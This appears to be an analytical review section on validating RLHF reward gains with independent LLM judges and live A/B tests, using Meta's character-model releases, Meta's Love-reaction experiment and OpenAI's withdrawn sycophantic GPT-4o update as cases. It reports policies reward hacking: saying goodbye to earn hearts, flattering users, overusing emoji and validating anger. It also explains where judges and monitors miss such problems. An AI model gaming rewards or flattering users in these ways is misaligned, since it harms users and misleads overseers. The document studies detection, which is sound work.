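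A judge is even less independent if it supplied any of the data. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4's labels to help compare ways of training a reward model. Methods that corrected suspect labels did worse than the usual method on the crowdworkers' original validation labels, but gave steadier results on GPT-4's labels. The researchers attributed the usual method's advantage to overfitting to noise. They then used a version of GPT-4 to judge the policies trained with each method. A win in that test partly reflects the earlier choice of a standard that favoured agreement with GPT-4's labels. The dependence would be stronger if GPT-4 had labelled the training pairs, because the reward model would then have learned to predict the judge's preferences.

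*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses its judge, a large Qwen model that can read images, only for evaluation, so training doesn't depend directly on the judge. The judge scores responses from before and after training on a scale from 0 to 10. The paper reports both the average change and the share of responses that got worse, so readers can see whether many responses declined even if the average rose. The judge may still share errors with the reward function.

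Two checks aren't independent if the same model judges both. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses GPT-4 both to calculate win rates and to flag responses that show signs of reward hacking, such as excessive caution, missing the point of the question, and wordy or repetitive text. This helps find known problems, but GPT-4 could miss the same invented fact in both tasks.

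A judge can also become less independent when developers repeatedly use its scores for tuning. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, the average reward of a policy trained with a new algorithm rose from 51.3 at step 150 to 70.3 at step 450, but the later checkpoints did worse on AlpacaEval. The paper attributes the decline to reward hacking and reports results for the step 150 checkpoint, which had a length-controlled win rate of 80.9%. The external judge was useful here because it exposed a gain in reward that didn't carry over. But since AlpacaEval results also guided the choice of checkpoint, the 80.9% is subject to the winner's curse. Testing whether the policy merely suits AlpacaEval's judge would also require a different judge or human raters.

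### What developers disclose

In *Gemma* (2024), its report on a family of small open models, Google DeepMind describes using a "high capacity model" during RLHF to compare the policy with baseline models, both to tune the training settings and to mitigate reward hacking. The report's account of RLHF doesn't name this judge, say whether it came from outside Google or give its verdicts, so readers can't tell whether the check ever caught a policy exploiting the reward model, or how the team responded.

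The team had also chosen its supervised training data by having a larger model compare responses in shuffled order. It used human evaluators for the final release candidates, a sensible safeguard after so much tuning against automatic judges. On about 1,000 prompts, the 7-billion-parameter Gemma had a human win rate of 61.2% against Mistral's model of similar size, with ties split evenly. Because this compares the finished model with a competitor, it doesn't show how much RLHF improved Gemma or whether the automatic judge had measured that improvement correctly.

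*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a chat model, describes its monitoring in more detail. The developers trained against a public reward model, with a length penalty, and scored the policy every five steps on prompts from the Arena-Hard v2 benchmark. They call this an external diagnostic, but the scores came from a reward model, not the benchmark's judge. The report also gives Arena-Hard v2 win rates for the finished model, which do come from another judge. Since the developers had already monitored the policy on those prompts, a new set would make a cleaner final test.

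## Checking reward gains against live users

Labelers and external judges mostly rate responses to prompts that other people wrote. An A/B test instead measures the behaviour of people who use the model for their own purposes. The developer randomly assigns users to the old or the new model and compares the two groups' behaviour. Because the assignment is random, a difference larger than the margin of error probably comes from the models rather than from the season or the mix of users.

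The test shows directly whether a higher reward score predicts what users do, but even with more users, it wouldn't show whether that behaviour means the model is better or safer.

### Meta's seven-day tests

Nie and colleagues built 15 versions of their character models. The first seven came before the public launch in July 2024, and Meta released the other eight over the following nine months. For each release, the researchers typically sent 10% of traffic to the new model and another 10% to the current one, then compared the two groups over seven days. They chose 10% as a compromise between speed, risk and statistical power.

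They report two measures. Engagement breadth is the average share of days on which a user engages with the product. If it rises from 20.0% to 20.4%, the relative lift is 2%. Engagement depth is the average amount of activity, such as messages sent, among users who were active at least once during the week.

Depth can mislead because the new model may change who counts as active. Suppose that in a control group of 100 people, 50 chat and send 20 messages each. In the test group, 50 people also send 20 each, but the new model attracts another 10 who send 5 each. Total messages rise by 5%, yet depth falls from 20 to 17.5. A developer should therefore also report activity per assigned user, including inactive users.

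Before launch, the reward model gave each version a higher win rate over its predecessor than human raters did. Small A/B tests of versions 2, 3 and 4 showed gains in breadth and depth, though only three of the six gains exceeded the margin of error. Across these versions, the win rate according to the reward model rose from 53.6% to 57.4%, while the win rate according to human raters fell from 51.3% to 50.2% and the depth gain fell from 3.2% to 2.1%. Live users thus agreed more with the human raters than with the reward model, but with only three versions and wide margins of error, this could easily be chance.

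The results after launch are more informative. The table gives each version's reward model win rate over the previous version and its engagement lift in the A/B test, with approximate 95% margins of error.

| Version | Win rate, internal traffic | Win rate, user traffic | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | 49.7% | 52.2% | −0.4% ± 1.3 | +3.5% ± 4.4 |
| V9 | 59.4% | 53.6% | +1.7% ± 1.0 | +1.4% ± 4.5 |
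| V10 | 65.8% | 63.7% | +2.1% ± 1.2 | +3.8% ± 3.5 |
| V11 | 63.7% | 66.5% | +4.5% ± 1.0 | +18.2% ± 2.5 |
| V12 | 43.7% | 70.7% | +0.05% ± 0.4 | −2.9% ± 2.7 |
| V13 | 57.3% | 58.8% | +2.1% ± 0.6 | +19.4% ± 2.3 |
| V14 | 57.3% | 68.1% | +8.8% ± 2.4 | +11.2% ± 3.9 |
| V15 | 50.3% | 55.7% | +0.4% ± 0.5 | +5.0% ± 1.0 |

Nie and colleagues say that seven of the eight versions improved both breadth and depth, but their figures show that only six did. V8 gained depth but lost a little breadth, and V12 gained breadth but lost depth. Four versions (V10, V11, V13 and V14) improved both by more than the margin of error.

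These are gains for whole releases, and some had little to do with the reward model. V9 introduced image generation on request, and V10 let the model decide for itself when to send a picture. Nie and colleagues attribute V9's breadth gain to images and call them the main driver of V10's. V14 replied in the user's language more often, with the match rate rising from 58% to 92% for Spanish and from 45% to 90% for Hindi written in Latin script. This may explain part of V14's breadth gain, which was the largest of all.

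Tests that change one thing at a time give clearer evidence. In one test, the researchers trained the same starting checkpoint on prompts from either the latest model's traffic or older models' traffic. Training on the newer prompts gave 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. In another, switching the training algorithm from online DPO to GRPO raised breadth by 1.5%.

### The failure of V12

V12, released in November 2024, had the highest reward model win rate of any version on user traffic, at 70.7%. Its win rate was only 43.7% on internal traffic, which comes from contractors and specialists who chat with the model for Meta. Among live users, breadth showed no measurable gain and depth was 2.9% lower.

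Nie and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning had pushed the policy into areas where the reward model was unreliable, and that the policy had overfitted to the user traffic behind the reward model's training data. Their description is not entirely clear about what diverged. The text compares win rates on two kinds of traffic, but a chart caption refers to separate reward models trained on each. If there were two reward models, the gap could come from differences between them as well as from the prompts.

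For evaluation, the researchers also used a second reward model, which didn't catch the problem. It compares two responses and picks the better one, while the reward model used in reinforcement learning scores one response at a time. The second model also favored V12, with a win rate of 66.8% on user traffic. Both reward models started from Llama 3.1 70B and trained on the same kind of preference data, so shared errors are unsurprising.

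Emoji use also surged in V12, according to Nie and colleagues, who then changed their annotation guidelines and training data to reduce it. The surge doesn't appear in their results table, where the share of responses containing emoji is 20.2% for V10, 15.9% for V11 and 16.7% for V12. The report of a surge and the table could both be right if the responses with emoji contained more of them, or if the surge occurred on other prompts. A developer who tracks a stylistic habit should therefore record how often it occurs within a response as well as how many responses contain it.

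The reward model may not have been the only cause of the increase in emoji. In a separate experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emoji from responses before the reward model scored them. The average number per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, apparently because the policy copied the style of earlier turns in the conversation. The team now cleans the training prompts as well.

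### Can eight deployments support a threshold?

After V12, Nie and colleagues adopted two rules. The reward model's win rate over the previous version should stay below 65%, ideally around 60%, and a large gap between the win rates on internal and user traffic should count as a warning.

The first rule fits Nie and colleagues' results poorly. Three versions had win rates above 65% on user traffic, and two of them, V11 and V14, had the largest breadth gains of the eight. Applied strictly, the rule would have blocked both. Nie and colleagues write that V13 to V15 stayed within the limit, but V14's win rate was 68.1%.

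A single failure can't establish where the limit lies. If the failure had occurred in one of the eight versions at random, there would have been a 3 in 8 chance that it was one of the three above 65%. The correlation between the win rate on user traffic and the breadth gain is 0.50 across all eight versions, with a 95% interval from about −0.3 to 0.9. Without V12, the correlation is 0.85. So whether a higher win rate looks like a good sign or barely informative depends on one release.

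The second rule looks more promising. V12's win rates differed by 27 points, and the next largest gap was 11 points, for V14. A gap is also easier to interpret, since it suggests that the improvement doesn't carry over from one kind of conversation to another. But the researchers found this rule by looking back at the same failure, and V14 shows that a moderate gap can accompany a large gain.

Another team shouldn't copy the 65% figure, because a win rate depends on the size of the update, the noise in the reward model and whether the developer counts wins or averages predicted preferences. To find its own limit, a developer could save several snapshots from one training run, with win rates of perhaps 55%, 60%, 65% and 70%, and test them on live users at the same time. The snapshots would differ mainly in how far training had gone, rather than in features, data or release date.

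### Three strengths of optimisation

A different Meta team ran an experiment close to this design. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would react to a response with a heart emoji, called a Love reaction. They then trained three policies that differed only in the weight placed on this reward model, alongside separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. The weight was 0 for the baseline policy, 0.1 for the moderate policy and 0.3 for the aggressive policy.

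The researchers assigned users at random to the three policies, with at least a million prompts in each arm. The moderate policy received 9.7% more Love reactions than the baseline, and the aggressive one 28% more.

Users mark only about 0.1% of responses, so a million prompts per policy would bring about 1,000 reactions for the baseline, 1,097 for the moderate policy and 1,280 for the aggressive one. The 95% intervals run from about 1% to 19% for the moderate gain and from 19% to 37% for the aggressive gain. Han and colleagues calculated these intervals as if every prompt were independent, but they randomised users, who may send many prompts each. If repeated prompts from the same users increase the variance by more than about 17%, the moderate gain is no longer statistically significant, while the aggressive gain would remain significant after a much larger increase.

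The reward model had predicted both gains fairly well. On a fixed set of prompts, the moderate policy's average score was 18% higher than the baseline's, and the aggressive policy's was 33% higher. Both figures fall within the intervals from the live test. The agreement is only approximate because the training data contained 100 times the natural share of Love reactions, which distorts the scale of the scores.

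The aggressive policy scored best of the three on the live metric, but its responses showed that it had learned to say goodbye more often. People often give a heart as they leave a conversation, and responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The word appeared in 0.72% of the baseline's responses, 2.0% of the moderate policy's and 2.8% of the aggressive policy's. When a user typed gibberish, the aggressive policy sometimes said goodbye at every turn. Both trained policies also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

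The goodbyes explain little of the measured gain. If each one doubled the chance of a heart, an extra 2.1% of responses containing "bye" would raise the reaction rate by about 2%, but the total rise was 28%. Other farewells would add something, but most of the increase probably came from the more cheerful tone the researchers also noticed. Reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Response length barely changed, so checking it would have revealed nothing.

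The average score from the helpfulness reward model also fell, from 1.53 for the baseline to 1.46 for the moderate policy and 1.28 for the aggressive one. The score's zero point is arbitrary, so the drops of 4% and 16% that Han and colleagues report have no clear meaning. The scores imply that labelers would prefer the baseline's response to the moderate policy's about 52% of the time and to the aggressive policy's about 56% of the time. The share of responses to adversarial prompts that violated safety rules rose from 11.4% to about 12.8% for both policies.

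The A/B test could not show that the goodbyes were a fault because it counted the same heart reactions that the policy was trained to obtain. It did confirm that the reward model predicted hearts. To learn whether the gain reflected anything besides more hearts, the researchers needed a measure outside the training reward, which they got here by reading the responses.

### Predicting a live test in advance

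If a reward model can forecast live results, a developer can use it to choose which candidate models to test on users. Han and colleagues checked this on ten earlier models that hadn't been trained on Love reactions. The average predicted Love score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in reactions in past A/B tests (95% interval about 0.80 to 0.99). They propose using the score to block releases that would reduce Love reactions, alongside checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety.

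They caution that long-term outcomes such as whether users stay are harder to predict. In a more recent study at Meta, *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) forecast one such outcome, week-long engagement with an assistant, by running each candidate model on 4,832 fixed conversations. A classifier predicts from each response whether the user would start another session within six hours. A second step, fitted to past experiments, converts the difference in average score between two models into an expected change in engagement.

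Li and colleagues kept this conversion unchanged and tested it on 113 comparisons from eight later experiments. They counted a prediction only if its interval excluded zero, and considered it correct only if the live result was significant in the same direction. Their main measure, F1, combines the share of these predictions that were correct with the share of significant live changes that the method correctly predicted.

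| Method | F1, earlier experiments | F1, later experiments | Calls in the wrong direction, later experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw classifier score | 75.8% | 34.3% | 31 |
| Score after conversion | 82.9% | 81.1% | 0 |

The raw score performed almost as well as the converted one on the 286 earlier comparisons, some of which the researchers had used during development. On new experiments, it often got the direction of the change wrong, so checking it only against past launches would have made it seem far more reliable than it was.

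This is stronger evidence than Meta's eight character releases can provide, because the researchers made every prediction before its experiment ran and compared many more candidates. However, the 113 comparisons come from eight experiments and often share a model, so they aren't independent. Li and colleagues also chose their analysis after seeing the outcomes. Predictions were less accurate when both models belonged to the same capability tier, as models from successive rounds of RLHF usually do. Most importantly, no policy had trained against the classifier, so the results don't show whether its forecasts would stay accurate under overoptimisation.

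A developer can apply the same procedure to an in-house reward model. Before each A/B test, the developer records the predicted change in the live metric and its uncertainty interval. Afterwards, the developer counts how many predictions were correct, how many missed a change, and how many got the direction wrong. Keeping separate counts for policies trained against the reward model would show whether that training had made the reward model's predictions worse.

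### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days. The update had made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. In an early assessment, OpenAI said the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

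The tests before release were mostly favourable. OpenAI's offline evaluations, which cover mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, "generally looked good", especially those of behaviour. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new model. In such tests, OpenAI looks at thumbs ratings, preferences between side-by-side responses, and usage patterns.

Some expert testers, who talk to each model before release, said that its behaviour felt slightly off. Several were concerned about changes in tone and style, but none of the hands-on testers explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test that measured it. The company chose the positive data over its testers' impressions and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

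*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from interviews with current and former OpenAI employees. The company had narrowed many candidate updates to a handful and tested them on users. One, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH did too much to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly.

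The thumbs ratings were a weak check on this update because OpenAI had also added them to the training reward. Love reactions were a weak check on Han and colleagues' policies for the same reason. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, the policy learns to flatter and its live ratings improve. Return visits were a more independent measure, but they also favoured HH.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early use had led it to change the system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic, which included the version OpenAI restored. Comparing a new model with the current one can't reveal a fault that both share.

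OpenAI announced several changes to its process:

- It would treat problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results look good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing.
- For some releases, it would let volunteers try the model and comment before launch.
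- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The first change matters most for interpreting reward gains, because it allows OpenAI to put a qualitative finding ahead of a favourable live result. OpenAI had also said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight. Its accounts show that a favourable live result didn't mean the model was fit for release, but they don't include reward scores or the size of the A/B gains, so outsiders can't tell how well the reward had predicted the live result.

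### Does engagement show a better model?

The argument for using engagement starts with the limits of paid labelers. Han and colleagues argue that labelers following guidelines may not share ordinary users' priorities, and that the real aim is to be useful to the people who talk to the model. Users also know why they asked, while labelers can only guess. Social chat has no correct answer to check against, so whether people choose to continue is at least relevant evidence.

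OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) rejects time spent as a goal, because a short visit often means the user got what they came for. But it counts daily, weekly and monthly returns as evidence that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". By this standard, Meta's breadth measure would be better evidence than its depth measure, because depth rises when people send more messages.

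Some of Meta's engagement gains probably reflect better responses. According to the detailed results, the character models refused 48.8% of harmless user requests at V9 and 14.9% at V14, although the main text gives lower figures. People had good reason to return to a model that refused less often and answered in their language. Yet V14, which had the largest breadth gain, scored 55.8% on the coding benchmark MBPP, down from 66.6% for V11. Coding hardly matters for a role-play character, but the drop shows that engagement can rise while an ability declines.

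The same behaviour can also mean different things in different products. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) describes an A/B test run that year of AI search on the Chinese platform RedNote, with 10% of traffic in each experimental group. It treats less need to rephrase a query as a sign that the first answer was enough. In a character chat, fewer messages would lower conversation depth and count as a loss. Even in search, some people may stop asking because they have given up. A developer should decide before the test which behaviour would indicate success, and why.

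The main objection is that people may enjoy and return to responses that are bad for them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants discussed situations with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. They rated the sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality and put more trust in the sycophantic model's competence and morals. The paper also found that the sycophantic model reduced people's prosocial intentions and encouraged dependence. A larger A/B test would measure users' approval more precisely, but it wouldn't show whether the responses were good for them.

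Nie and colleagues found a version of this problem in their own data. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and compliments are common, so models trained to predict thumbs-up learned to score flattery highly. They also scored long answers above clarifying questions, because people rated the final answer rather than the question that made it possible. The team decided to use these models only to help rank candidate responses for supervised training, not directly as a reward in reinforcement learning.

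Retention is better evidence than an emoji reaction because a single compliment is less likely to bring a user back than to earn a reaction. But the link between the two is slight. Han and colleagues chose Love reactions partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. A rise of 10 percentage points in a user's rate of Love reactions was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. The aggressive policy raised the overall rate by only 0.028 percentage points. If the rate means the same thing in both analyses, that increase would raise the odds of staying by about 0.02%, even assuming that Love reactions cause people to stay. The paper gives no retention figures for the three arms, which would have been a more direct test.

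Retention is also an imperfect measure, because people come back out of dependence too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe research in which OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that heavy use caused harm, since distress may have led people to use it more, but developers can't assume that heavy users benefit most.

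An average can also hide serious harm to a small group. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report OpenAI's later estimate that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a new model raised that share to 0.10%. Average engagement would barely change, and might even rise. A developer with hundreds of millions of users could run an A/B test with about 150,000 users in each arm, which would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But the developer would have to measure signs of distress in both arms, and OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for them when it tested HH.
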